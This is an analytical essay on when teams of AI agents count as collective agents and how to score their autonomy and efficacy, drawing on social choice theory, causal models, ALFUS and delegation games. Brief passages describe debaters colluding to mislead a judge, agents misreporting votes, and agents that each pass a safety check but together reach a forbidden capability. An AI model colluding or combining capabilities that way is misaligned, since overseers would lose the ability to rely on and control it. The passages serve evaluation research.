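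A group agent also has to be at least somewhat rational, because there is no reason to explain its behaviour through beliefs and goals if the behaviour doesn't fit them. Occasional lapses don't disqualify it, just as they don't disqualify people. But List puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a group is an agent, because groups lack the strong presumption of agency that humans have.

### How a group's beliefs can differ from its members'

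Suppose three AI agents review a software update. The team should release the update only if it works (p) and it is secure (q). List uses the following pattern of beliefs to show how majority voting can go wrong:

| | p: it works | q: it is secure | p and q: release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

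The majority views are inconsistent, even though each member's views are consistent. Most members accept that the update works, and most accept that it is secure, but most reject the claim that it is both. A team that adopted the majority view on every question couldn't act sensibly on its beliefs, because they would support both releasing the update and holding it back.

One repair is to vote only on p and q and derive the decision from the results. The team then releases the update, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. With three requirements, the team can release an update that every member would have held back. This happens if each member doubts a different requirement, because each requirement then passes by two votes to one.

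Other rules besides majority voting have the same problem. List and Pettit showed that, except in special cases, no rule that settles each question only from the members' views on that question can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group beliefs on connected questions. Predicting whether the team will release the update therefore requires knowing the members' views on p and q and the team's procedure, as well as their views on the release.

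The case supports only the conclusion that a group must sometimes overrule its majority to act consistently. The members' views and the procedure together still determine the team's beliefs. The case also doesn't prove that the team is an agent, because an opinion poll can produce the same inconsistent majorities without being one.

Voting on p and q also gives members a reason to misreport. Member 2 thinks the update works but is insecure, and can block the release by voting that the update doesn't work. The team would then record that the update doesn't work, though only one member believes this. Whether AI agents would misreport in this way depends on whether they care more about the outcome or about answering truthfully.

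### A test based on prediction

List and Pettit's conditions leave an assessor with the job of finding a team's beliefs and goals, which may be scattered over many logs and models. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, avoid this by treating the group as a black box. They count it as a collective agent when a simpler model, with one rational decision-maker in place of the group, predicts its behaviour. Their test goes roughly like this:

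1. Build a detailed causal model of the group. It includes the members' decisions, chance events and each member's utility (a number that the member tries to make as large as possible). It also includes how each member's policy would change if other parts of the system worked differently.
2. Build a simpler model in which one decision-maker with one utility stands in for the group.
3. Write a translation between the models, which gives the counterparts of each variable and of each intervention (a change that someone makes to the system from outside).
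4. Intervene in the detailed model, make the matching intervention in the simple one, and compare the outcomes. The probabilities have to agree for every intervention that the translation covers, and also when nobody intervenes.
5. Check that the decision-maker in the simple model always chooses a policy that is best for its utility.

In symbols, the requirement in step 4 is P(τ(V) | y) = P\*(V\* | ω(y)). The left side is the distribution of the detailed model's outcomes V under an intervention y, after τ translates those outcomes into the simple model's terms. The right side is the distribution of the simple model's outcomes V\* under the translated intervention ω(y).

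The interventions matter because a fixed habit can look like a goal. A purchasing team that has always ordered from the same cheap supplier might be minimising costs or following an old list. If the supplier doubles its prices, only a team that minimises costs will switch.

### The actor and the critic

Jørgensen and colleagues examine a common design in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. In this design, an actor chooses an action, and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor maximises the critic's prediction, and the critic minimises its own prediction error. Neither part maximises the reward itself, but the pair seems to have that goal.

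The simplest version has two actions and two states. Suppose action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.9, and action 0 does so with probability 0.2. State 1 gives a reward with probability 0.6, and state 0 with probability 0.1. The critic's best prediction for action 1 is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, and for action 0 it is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. The actor therefore chooses action 1, as a single agent maximising the reward would.

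Swapping the reward probabilities, to 0.1 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 0, changes the critic's predictions to 0.15 for action 1 and 0.50 for action 0. The actor then switches to action 0, as a single reward-maximiser would. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair's choice matches a single reward-maximiser's for every such setting of the probabilities, so the pair passes their test as one agent whose goal is the reward.

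Treating the actor and critic as one agent also reveals an incentive that an assessor can miss by examining them separately. A standard method for analysing single agents suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the state, but the pair does, because the state determines the reward.

However, the result holds only for the interventions the translation covers, which are changes to the action, the state and the reward. Changes to the critic are not covered because it has no counterpart in the simple model. If someone tampered with the critic so that it gave the worse action the higher prediction, the actor would choose that action, and the single-agent model would predict the wrong one. The pair can therefore be treated as one agent only while the critic works correctly. For an AI team, an assessor would similarly have to say under which failures and attacks the claim of agency should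 still hold.

### Two agents with the same goal

The actor and the critic pass the test even though their goals differ, but two agents with the same goal can fail it. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each agent receives two points if both choose 1, one point if both choose 0, and nothing if they choose differently.

A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1, but two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, where neither gains by switching alone. The detailed two-agent model therefore has two stable outcomes, while the simple single-agent model has only one, so the simple model is not a valid substitute.

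The result changes if each agent instead picks the option that would turn out best if the other then adapted to it. Both choose 1, and the pair passes. Giving every member of a team the same objective is therefore not enough to make the team one agent, because how the members reason about one another also matters. Jørgensen and colleagues note that this may matter especially for AI agents, which may deal with copies of themselves or be able to read one another's parameters.

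### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also tried an approximate version of the test on a simulation of 1,000 citizens divided among five countries. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but are harmed by the world's total pollution. The interventions make pollution less attractive to particular citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. The detailed model includes every citizen, while the simple one treats each country as a single agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's.

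A neural network learned from 1,000 sampled interventions how changes in the citizens' preferences affect the countries' preferences. The simple model then predicted each country's pollution under 500 new interventions. The baseline always predicted the outcome that would occur without any intervention.

| Voting method | Error of the agent model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
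| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

Under VCG, payments give citizens an incentive to report their preferences truthfully, and the country chooses the pollution level that maximizes their total utility. That total has exactly the form the simple model assumes, so the country is a perfect collective agent by construction, and the remaining error comes from fitting the model. Median voting is more informative because the countries behaved nearly like agents of this form even though nothing in the setup guaranteed that they would.

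A random dictator is one citizen, drawn by lot, whose preferences decide for the whole country. To help the model in this case, Jørgensen and colleagues gave it an estimate based on the citizens' true parameters, but it still did worse than the baseline, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning the translation. In any one draw, the country acts on the dictator's coherent preferences, but those preferences change with the next draw. A bad score on this test can therefore mean either that there is no agent or that there is one whose goal the observer couldn't learn.

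The simulation measures collective agency by degree, which suits a field that grades agenticness. But nobody has said how small the approximation error must be before a group counts as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues think the right measure of approximation depends on the context, and they present the simulation as a proof of concept with unrealistic assumptions.

### When fixed policies rule out an agent

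For safety, it would be useful to know in advance that a group cannot be an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove one such result, Proposition 16. It is about "non-trivial" agents, meaning agents whose policy changes in at least some circumstances. A merged decision-maker cannot be a non-trivial agent if the simple model passes the prediction test and three conditions hold:

- Someone could bring about every situation in the simple model by intervening in the detailed one.
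- The translation loses no information about what the merged decision-maker observes before it acts.
- Each member that makes up the decision-maker has a fixed policy, which stays the same however the rest of the system changes.

The proof compares any two situations in the simple model. Interventions in the detailed model can produce both, and the members respond to their inputs by the same rules in each. Since the translation keeps those inputs distinct and the two models agree, the merged decision-maker must follow the same rule in both situations. It never adapts, so it is not a non-trivial agent.

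A fixed sequence of simple programs that pass results along would probably meet these conditions. Large AI teams are harder cases, partly because observers tend to describe them coarsely. Suppose a team responds differently to urgent and routine requests, but the simple model records only "a request came in". If the share of urgent requests rises, the team will appear to have changed its policy even though no member has, and the proposition then offers no assurance.

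The third condition is also hard to apply to language models. A model with fixed weights has, in one sense, a fixed policy for turning text into text, so a team of such models might meet the condition however cleverly it responded to news in its prompts. If the modeller instead treats a new instruction in the prompt as changing the policy, the team fails the condition. The proposition doesn't settle which description to use. A team that fails the conditions also isn't necessarily an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues call the proposition a first example and want a fuller theory of when collective agency emerges.

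### Goals that fit any behaviour

An obvious objection to the test is that every system fits some goal. If a utility function gives every outcome the same value, anything a system does is a best choice, so even a rock is perfectly rational. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this, but reply that such a model makes no false predictions and no useful ones. Their requirement that an agent be non-trivial is meant to address this objection.

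Requiring a non-trivial agent to change its policy in some circumstances excludes the rock, which never does, but it doesn't fully meet the objection. The definition still allows the agent's utility to be constant, so a random number generator whose odds drifted with changes elsewhere in the system would qualify. The definition seems to need a further requirement, that the goal rule out at least some of the things the system could have done.

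Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have long known that several goals can usually explain the same actions, so even a useful goal may not be the only one that fits. The test could therefore show that a team behaves like one agent without identifying its goal, which an overseer would probably care about more.

### Whether prediction is enough

Jørgensen and colleagues call rational, goal-directed behaviour a useful starting point for agency, but don't claim that it is all agency involves. Many philosophers require more before they count a group as an agent, for example that its members share intentions or keep one another in mind as collaborators.

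The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends a view close to the prediction test, that something is an agent if people can usefully and extensively predict its behaviour by treating it as one. List disagrees slightly. He takes predictability as good evidence that something meets the conditions for agency, but thinks it is an agent because it actually has representing and motivating states and can act on them. The two views may differ on whether a market is an agent if it behaves like a single bargain-hunter but doesn't, as a whole, represent or aim at anything.

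List argues that if social scientists can't make sense of some groups without treating them as agents, they have a provisional reason to believe that those groups are agents. Explanations that rely on treating groups as agents include the theory of the firm and game-theoretic accounts of the Cold War. Critics reply that explanations should posit no more minds than they need, and that individual minds may be enough. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) asks whether groups really exist, and compares List and Pettit's account with an evolutionary one in which individuals synchronise their intentions.

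A group that passes the prediction test doesn't automatically satisfy List's premise. The test starts from a detailed model of the members, and the simple model only has to agree with it. Anyone with the detailed model could in principle do without the collective agent, but Jørgensen and colleagues give practical reasons to use the simple model. The detailed model may be a black box or take too much computation to run, and some questions, such as how one country would react to another's policy, are easier to ask about whole countries. These are good reasons to treat a group as an agent when predicting its behavior, but weaker reasons to think it is one.

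### Applying the test to language models

Jørgensen and colleagues only sketch how their test could work for teams of language models. One possible use is in debate, a proposed safety method in which two models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. If the debaters colluded and became a collective agent with some other aim, the judge could no longer rely on them to expose each other's errors.

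Their models also describe stable outcomes, not how agents learn. Agents that keep adjusting to one another can cycle through strategies without settling, and the current test doesn't capture such a group. The same problem could arise in teams of language models if their members keep updating shared notes and changing their behaviour in response.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) uses information theory to study whether groups of language models act as integrated units or as loose collections. When the researchers prompted the agents to reason about one another's thinking, the groups moved from disordered interaction towards stable, aligned goals. This fits the example of two agents with a shared goal, where the outcome also depended on how each reasoned about the other. The paper also found that teams need shared objectives and complementary contributions from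 their members to perform well, but it leaves open when such coordination emerges across different tasks and measures.

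## Deriving a collective's scores from its members' scores

A team of AI agents can have a profile whether or not it counts as an agent. The easiest way to produce that profile would be to calculate it from its members' scores. If an independent body has already certified each agent, as Feng and colleagues propose for autonomy, a scorer could look up the certificates and combine them without watching the team work.

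An aggregation rule does this combining. It takes the members' scores on a dimension and returns a score for the collective. There are five obvious candidates:

- Highest: the collective gets the best score that any one member has.
- Lowest: it gets the worst score that any member has.
- Median: it gets the middle score when the members stand in order.
- Mean: it gets the total of the scores divided by the number of members.
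- Sum: it gets the total.

### Levels that only rank

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels form an ordinal scale, so their numbers give the order of the levels but not the distance between them. Nobody has measured whether the step from A.1 to A.2 is as big as the step from A.4 to A.5, where the principal loses control.

The mean treats the labels as quantities, so which team scores higher can depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose team X has one member at A.1 and one at A.4, while both members of team Y are at A.2. The means are 2.5 and 2, so X looks more autonomous. If levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 are renumbered as 1, 5, 6 and 7, the agents and the order of the levels stay the same, but X now has a mean of 4 and Y has a mean of 5.

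Summing the members' scores has the same defect and a worse one, which is that low scores can add up to a high one. Five agents at A.1, each able to do only one automated task, would add up to A.5, which is full autonomy. A sixth would push the total past the top of the scale.

The highest and lowest member scores correspond to the same levels under any numbering of the scale that preserves their order. The same is true of the median when the number of members is odd. When it is even, the scorer has to choose the lower or upper of the two middle scores, because averaging them would treat the labels as quantities.

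For a collective made up of teams, though, the median can depend on whether the scorer takes each team's median first. Suppose three teams of three agents have autonomy levels of 1, 1 and 4; 1, 1 and 4; and 4, 4 and 4. The median of all nine agents is A.4, but the teams' medians are 1, 1 and 4, and the median of those is A.1. The highest and lowest rules give the same answer whether or not the scorer groups the agents first.

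The efficacy matrix has the same weakness, because it in effect adds steps of impact to steps of environment. The matrix should therefore be used with care, and its example does not justify adding scores.

 

Some quantities behind the levels do allow arithmetic. For example, a scorer can average plan length, the rough measure of goal complexity, in hours or steps, though the average may not describe the team.

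### When the best member, the worst member or the total decides

Psychologists have studied a similar question in groups of people. Steiner (1966) argued in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity* that what a group accomplishes depends on its task and on its members' resources, motivation and coordination. Steiner's later typology sorts tasks by how the members' contributions combine. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) applies this typology to teams of language models. *Task performance*, a set of course notes from the University of Oregon, lists how the group's performance relates to its members' performance for each type of task.

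| Type of task | What counts | Example with AI agents | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum or pool of contributions | Each agent adds ideas to one list | Better than the best member |
| Compensatory | The average of the estimates | Each agent forecasts next month's sales | Better than most members |
| Disjunctive | The best contribution | Each agent looks for the same bug | As good as the best member, if the group recognises the right answer |
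| Conjunctive | The worst contribution | Each agent does one stage, and every stage has to work | As good as the worst member |
| Discretionary | Whatever the group decides | An orchestrator weighs the answers | Depends on how the group combines them |

Fortuna and Bertalanič stress that the type describes how contributions are combined, not a property of a benchmark. A programming job is conjunctive if each agent writes one stage of a strict pipeline, but disjunctive if every agent attempts the whole job and a reliable test picks out a program that works. The team's designer therefore has a large influence on whether the result depends on the worst member or the best.

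Even when the type is clear, applying the highest or lowest rule to members' overall scores can give the wrong result, because Steiner's types describe how contributions to one particular task combine. Suppose three agents each solve 40% of the bugs they are given, their failures are independent, and the team solves a bug if any agent does. The highest rule gives the team a score of 40%, but because different agents solve different bugs, the team solves 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of them. In a pipeline, the lowest rule gives a score that is too high. If three stages each work 90% of the time, again independently, the lowest rule gives 90%, but all three work only 73% of the time.

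These figures are potentials. Steiner subtracts "process loss", the part of its potential that a group wastes through poor coordination or low motivation. Copies of one language model also tend to fail on the same problems, and Fortuna and Bertalanič found that voting realised almost none of the potential gain when the models answered directly. For human teams, it remains unclear when interacting groups beat independent work, according to *The Task Space*, a paper on team research.

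The types apply only loosely to agenticness, because agenticness isn't performance, but they suggest that different dimensions of one profile may need different rules. In a pipeline, an agent that stops for human approval delays every later stage, while in a team that works in parallel it delays only its own share of the work.

### A planner, an operator and a checker

In a hypothetical waterworks, three AI systems run the pumps and valves. The planner decides how much water to send where, but when scored alone, it only advises the staff. The operator only sets valves as instructed, but those settings have substantial and lasting physical effects. The checker tests plans on a simulated copy of the plant. The table gives illustrative scores for each system, followed by the profiles that the three surviving rules produce.

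| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | A.3 | E.2 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Operator | A.1 | E.4 | GC.1 | G.1 |
| Checker | A.2 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.2 |
| Highest | A.3 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Lowest | A.1 | E.1 | GC.1 | G.1 |
| Median | A.2 | E.2 | GC.2 | G.2 |

The choice of rule partly determines how agentic a team is judged to be, before anyone has examined the team itself. Under the median rule, this team is less agentic than its own planner, which scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on three. Under the lowest rule, no team can be more agentic than any of its members. The highest rule makes this team more agentic than each of its three members, but no team can score higher on any dimension than the member that scores highest on it.

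If the planner instructs the operator directly and the operator's commands go straight to the valves, the team has an intermediate impact on a physical environment, which is E.4 in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix. If a switch in the control room instead sends the operator's commands to a screen, and a technician has to carry out each one by hand, the same three AI systems affect the water supply only through a human. The environment is then mediated, so the team's intermediate impact is E.3.

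Taking the highest member score gives E.4 for both arrangements, which is correct for the first but wrong for the second. Taking the median gives E.2 and taking the lowest gives E.1, and both scores are wrong for both arrangements.

The drop to E.3 may understate the second arrangement's efficacy, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition counts the environment as mediated even if a technician turns every valve without thinking. But the technician could refuse, and works more slowly than the software.

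### Two ways to surpass the members

When the planner instructs the operator directly, the team can have a combination of scores that no member has alone. The planner can balance many subgoals but can't move a valve, while the operator can move valves but pursues one simple goal. Together they can carry out a complicated plan with physical effects. The team's GC.4 comes from the planner and its E.4 from the operator, so neither exceeds the highest member score, but a regulator should worry more about one system with both scores than about two systems with one each.

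The combined profile is accurate only if the members' abilities work together. If nobody reads the planner's plans and the operator follows a fixed timetable, the highest rule still gives GC.4 and E.4, so the profile describes two separate activities as if they were one.

A collective could also score above the highest member score on some dimension, which is impossible under the highest rule. This can happen when an action needs several abilities and each member has only some of them, such as when two agents each hold one of the two keys needed to operate a machine.

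*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) shows formally that two agents can each pass a safety check that they fail as a pair. It represents a system as a set of capabilities, with composition rules under which having certain capabilities produces new ones. Applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears gives every capability the system can reach. Suppose a forbidden capability f requires both u₁ and u₂. An agent with only one of these never reaches f, but an agent with u₁ and an agent with u₂ together reach it in one step.

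Spera describes the example as deliberately minimal and notes that security researchers have studied the same pattern for decades as privilege escalation. How often the pattern occurs matters more. In 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. Because the records concern tools rather than teams, they show that such steps are common but don't show that teams often gain forbidden abilities.

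A new capability raises a score only if it separates one level from the next. If f is the ability to affect the physical world, which neither agent has alone, the pair's efficacy can be higher than either member's. If f is another way of doing what they could already do, the score may stay the same.

### Why the members' scores are not enough

The two arrangements of the waterworks also give an argument against every rule that uses only members' scores, including weighted and more complicated rules. The members' efficacy scores are (2, 4, 1) in both arrangements, but the collective's correct score is 4 when the commands go straight to the valves and 3 when the technician carries them out. Any such rule would return the same score for both arrangements, so it would be wrong for at least one.

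A team's score can fall outside the range of its members' scores, so the lowest and highest can't serve as limits. In the two-key case, the team scores above its highest member. It can score below its lowest if, say, the operator waits for the checker's approval before every command, while the checker waits for the operator's report before approving anything. The team then never moves a valve, even though each member works when scored alone.

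In *Aggregativity*, the philosopher William Wimsatt (1997) treats a property of a system as emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised, and as aggregative if the whole is just the sum of its parts. A pile of bricks weighs the same however it is stacked, but only some ways of stacking it will hold up a roof. Efficacy is more like the ability to hold up a roof, because it depends on how the collective's members are organised.

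Wimsatt considers emergence in this sense compatible with explaining the whole through its parts. *Arrangement and the Properties of Parts Manifest in Wholes*, a philosophy paper, disputes that rearranging parts shows a whole to be something over and above them. The paper could be right, but that wouldn't make any aggregation rule work. The members and their arrangement may together determine everything the team does, but a rule that ignores the arrangement would still lack information it needs.

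Experimental evidence suggests that the arrangement of a collective's members affects its decisions even when their tools stay the same. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had language models acting as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate judge 5,760 invented credit applications. Each agent saw the earlier agents' judgements, and the last one made the binding decision. The researchers kept the model and the prompts fixed within each run and tried all 24 orders of the roles. Approval rates varied widely with the order, and were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did.

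When the four agents voted independently instead, the order no longer mattered. But this parallel version also adds a judge to combine the votes, so it changes the membership as well as the arrangement. The 24 orders differ only in arrangement, but their approval rates don't measure agenticness, and all 24 teams might get the same profile under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme. The experiment supports the general claim that a team's members alone don't determine what it does, while the waterworks example shows how a difference in arrangement can change a score.

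*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a related result, that safety is not compositional. A property is compositional if a system has it whenever every agent in the system has it. The paper constructs two agents that are each safe on every input when run alone but can end up requesting a dangerous program when run together. It also treats a system of agents as a single larger agent, which suggests scoring the team directly instead of aggregating its members' scores.

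### Scoring members in place

The natural reply is that the waterworks argument uses a score the operator earned in the wrong setting. An operator whose commands go to a technician's screen has E.3, even if it was certified at E.4. If the scorer rates every member in its place in the team, the members' scores already reflect the arrangement, and the highest rule gives the right answer for both arrangements.

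Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework gives this reply some support, because a model's profile already depends on its tools and its environment. An agent's teammates are part of its environment, so the operator may have no efficacy independent of its setting. The reply also defeats the argument as applied to these two arrangements, because the members' scores now differ between them.

When the planner instructs the operator directly, its decisions change the water supply with no human in between. This makes it unclear whether the planner's efficacy in place should include those effects.

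If it should, the planner scores A.3, E.4, GC.4 and G.3, the same profile that the highest rule gave the team. The scorer has then already worked out what the whole team can do and recorded it as the planner's score, so aggregating the members' scores afterwards adds no information.

If each member's score counts only what that member does itself, the rule for combining scores is nontrivial, but the result can omit joint effects. In the two-key case, neither agent opens anything by turning its own key. Crediting each agent with opening the machine would capture the joint effect, but only by including the team's ability in the members' scores.

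Scoring in place also brings back the work that aggregation was meant to avoid. A certificate from one team would not indicate how an agent would score in another, and the operator would need rescoring whenever someone flipped the switch in the control room. In-place scores are still useful for finding where to intervene. Unlike a single team score, they show that routing one agent's commands through a technician lowers the whole team's efficacy.

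Another way to avoid the argument is to use a rule that takes the members' arrangement as well as their scores. Steiner's typology is roughly a rule of this kind. But the scores may still be too coarse. E.4 covers both an intermediate impact on a physical environment and a comprehensive impact on a mediated one. Putting a technician after the first kind of agent lowers the score to E.3, while the second kind already acts through humans and stays at E.4. A scorer given only the number 4 and a complete diagram of the team couldn't tell which case applied.

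Spera's method avoids this by pooling the members' capabilities instead of their scores. It then applies the composition rules and checks whether the result includes anything forbidden. A computer can do this quickly once the capabilities and rules are listed. Listing the capabilities is the hard part, because a general-purpose language model has no obvious inventory of them. The method also assumes that adding a member never removes a capability, so it can't represent the operator and the checker waiting for each other forever.

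All of this favours testing the team itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises deployers to test for behaviours that emerge from interaction, even if evaluators have found each agent safe to deploy.

Wimsatt later warned that people are easily fooled into thinking a property is aggregative, for example by approximating or by extending a result from some conditions to others. An aggregation rule could seem reliable for the same reasons. If a company's teams all send their commands directly to the equipment, taking the highest member's score may match the teams' efficacy for years, then fail the first time someone puts a technician between a team and the equipment.

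### ALFUS and the scoring of missions

Robotics engineers faced these problems two decades ago, when the US military wanted to specify how autonomous its unmanned vehicles should be. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsored a working group on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). *Toward a Generic Model for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2003) presented an early version of the framework, which described autonomy in three tiers: the subsystem, the system, and the system of systems, such as a group of vehicles.

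The fuller scheme has three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) set it out with the working group in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II*. The group did not measure autonomy by human independence alone because a washing machine needs no help during a wash, but nobody would call it highly autonomous.

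To score a vehicle, an assessor breaks its mission into tasks and subtasks, rates the smallest ones on a set of metrics, and combines those ratings through weighted averages into a score for the whole mission. In one illustration, a subtask called "move to standoff position" gets 6 on a metric with weight 1 and 8 on a metric with weight 1.2, so its score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8.

This calculation divides by 2, whereas a weighted average would divide by the total weight of 2.2 and give about 7.1. As a result, a subtask with 10 on both metrics would score 11, although the reference levels stop at 10. The document doesn't specify whether the weights should add up to a fixed number.

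ALFUS also has the problem with ordinal levels. Averaging makes sense only if the sizes of the steps between levels are meaningful, but the ALFUS guidelines allow unequal steps between levels of autonomy, and some participants suggested a logarithmic scale. The working group recognized that averages can mislead. A vehicle with poor perception can't carry out sophisticated tactics however good its tactical software is, so the document recommends using the lower of the two scores in that case, which is Steiner's conjunctive rule applied within a single machine.

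The group was also wary of combining the three axes into a single score. It asked whether scores of 5, 5 and 5 are comparable to 2, 5 and 8, or to 7, 2 and 6, since each set adds up to 15. It left the question open but generally thought that a single number oversimplifies.

ALFUS can score a group's mission like any other, by averaging over the mission's tasks rather than over the vehicles' scores. Its reference table for mission complexity puts subsystem skills near the bottom, followed by tasks for one vehicle, missions for a team, and missions for a "team of teams" at level 10. Coordination between vehicles counts as part of the mission's difficulty, whereas averaging the members' scores leaves it out.

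A drawback is that being a team can raise the score almost by itself. Ten robot mowers that divide up a field would have a collaborative mission, even though the mowing is no harder. Huang and colleagues partly corrected for this by using many metrics and by noting that a single vehicle can also face a complex task, such as finding a particular person in a large city. They never settled how scores for low-level tasks should contribute to scores for higher-level ones, or whether a system's level should be an average over all its missions. They recognised that averaging over every mission in every environment would take an enormous amount of work.

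### Separate measures for individuals and groups

Another precedent drops the idea of deriving one set of scores from the other. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study situations where several people each delegate to their own AI agent, and the agents then deal with one another. They define four measures:

- Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's.
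- Individual capability is how well an agent does for itself, given what the others do. An agent that always picks its best available response gets 1.
- Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another.
- Collective capability is how far the agents overcome the losses that come from each pursuing its own interest.

In the main example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a road along the beachfront. A car's payoff is 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront, but if both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or by 2 on the beachfront. Each entry lists car 1's payoff, then car 2's.

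| | Car 2 takes the autobahn | Car 2 takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 takes the autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Car 1 takes the beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other car does, so two perfectly capable cars both take it and get 3 each. If one took the beachfront instead, the average would be 4, the best available.

Sourbut and colleagues measure collective capability by how much of that gap the agents close. When every agent is individually perfect, collective capability is (W − W₀) / (W\* − W₀), where W is the agents' average payoff, W₀ is the average at the worst stable outcome, and W\* is the best possible average. Two cars on the autobahn get (3 − 3) / (4 − 3) = 0, the lowest possible collective capability, although each car has the highest possible individual capability. A pair that could agree to split up would average 4 and have a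 collective capability of 1.

Their Proposition 1 generalizes this point by showing that, for any fixed values of three of the four measures, there are games in which the fourth takes each value between 0 and 1. One therefore cannot use the agents' individual capabilities to bound their capability as a group without also knowing something about the game.

This is less surprising than it looks, because Sourbut and colleagues set out to define measures that could vary independently, and other definitions might have produced a connection. Their results about outcomes depend less on the choice of definitions. They prove that agents with perfect individual alignment and capability can still come arbitrarily close to the worst possible joint result, even when the game has only one stable outcome. In some games, tiny individual mistakes also compound until nearly everything is lost.

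Sourbut and colleagues use "capability" to mean success at getting what one wants, which the frameworks are mostly designed to keep separate from agenticness. Each agent in their setting also has its own principal, so the setting resembles the agents of several firms more than the waterworks team. They leave cases without this one-to-one match for future work.

Because of this separation, an evaluator who has seen agents act only alone or only together can't tell how well the agents would do in the other setting. Sourbut and colleagues could estimate upper bounds on both individual and collective capability from observations of both settings. Even then, in 100 randomly generated games of various sizes, they found capability much harder to infer than alignment, because agents with fixed abilities may never produce the better or worse outcomes that an evaluator needs for comparison.

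## Autonomy when AI systems oversee one another

A team can be more autonomous than any of its members, without gaining any new ability, because its members can oversee one another. Autonomy is freedom from external direction. When one agent approves another's actions, that oversight is external to the second agent but internal to their team.

### Whose direction counts

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow an agent's principal to be another AI system, so anything outside the agent, including other members of its team, can lower its autonomy score. Autonomy in this sense can be called member-relative.

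Human-relative autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without direction from people, whether or not other AI systems direct it. Directness of impact is a similar concept, and Chan and colleagues take the principal to be human. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* also uses "autonomy" in the human-relative sense. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* includes a table of agentic levels with a column for who is in control, where the only options are the human and the system.

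The same agent can rate low on one reading and high on the other. Suppose one agent writes rejection letters to job applicants, and a second AI system must approve each letter before it is sent. The first agent has very low member-relative autonomy because it can't send anything alone, but its directness of impact is as high as possible because no person intervenes between its decision and the applicant.

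Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's paper contains both readings. Its definition allows the overseer to be an AI, but its discussion of governance treats autonomy as important because it reflects how far a system can operate independently of humans. The difference doesn't matter for a single agent with a human principal, but it can move the score of a team whose members direct one another from one end of the scale to the other.

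### Three agents that approve one another

Imagine that a company leaves its recruitment to three agents, with no human involvement. A screener picks applicants for interview, an interviewer questions them in writing and scores their answers, and a writer sends the offers and rejections. The screener has to approve the interviewer's scores, the interviewer has to approve the writer's letters, and the writer has to approve the screener's shortlists.

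Approvals can't need approval, or the team would never do anything. Each agent therefore reviews another agent's work without oversight and does everything else under direct oversight. This is almost exactly Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's description of A.1, so if AI oversight counts, every agent scores A.1.

The team as a whole scores A.5, because it does all its tasks and nothing outside it oversees or controls any of them. This score assumes that the team also starts each round of recruitment itself, for instance when a vacancy appears in the staff database. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave AlphaGo only A.3, partly because people had to start and end its games.

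All three agents score A.1, so an aggregation rule that picks one member's score can't give the team A.5. In the waterworks example, taking the highest score worked once the members were scored as parts of the system. That doesn't help here, because these scores already reflect each agent's place in the team, and the team's arrangement makes them low.

On the human-relative reading, the gap disappears because no person directs the screener, the interviewer or the writer, so each gets A.5 and so does the team. The team's higher member-relative score therefore comes from moving the boundary, which turns three external overseers into internal ones, rather than from an ability that emerges when the agents work together.

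### Adding a human to the team's oversight

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions for a human overseer. A human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Adding a person to the recruitment team in any of these positions leaves each agent at A.1 on the member-relative reading, because the agents still approve one another's work. The team's own score changes, and the table gives a plausible level for each arrangement.

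| What the person does | The team's level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A.5 | Nobody outside the team oversees it |
| Approves every letter before it goes out | A.3 | The team does most of the work but needs a person for the critical decisions |
| Reads a sample of the logs and can correct decisions | A.4 | The team normally works alone, and a person steps in when something looks wrong |
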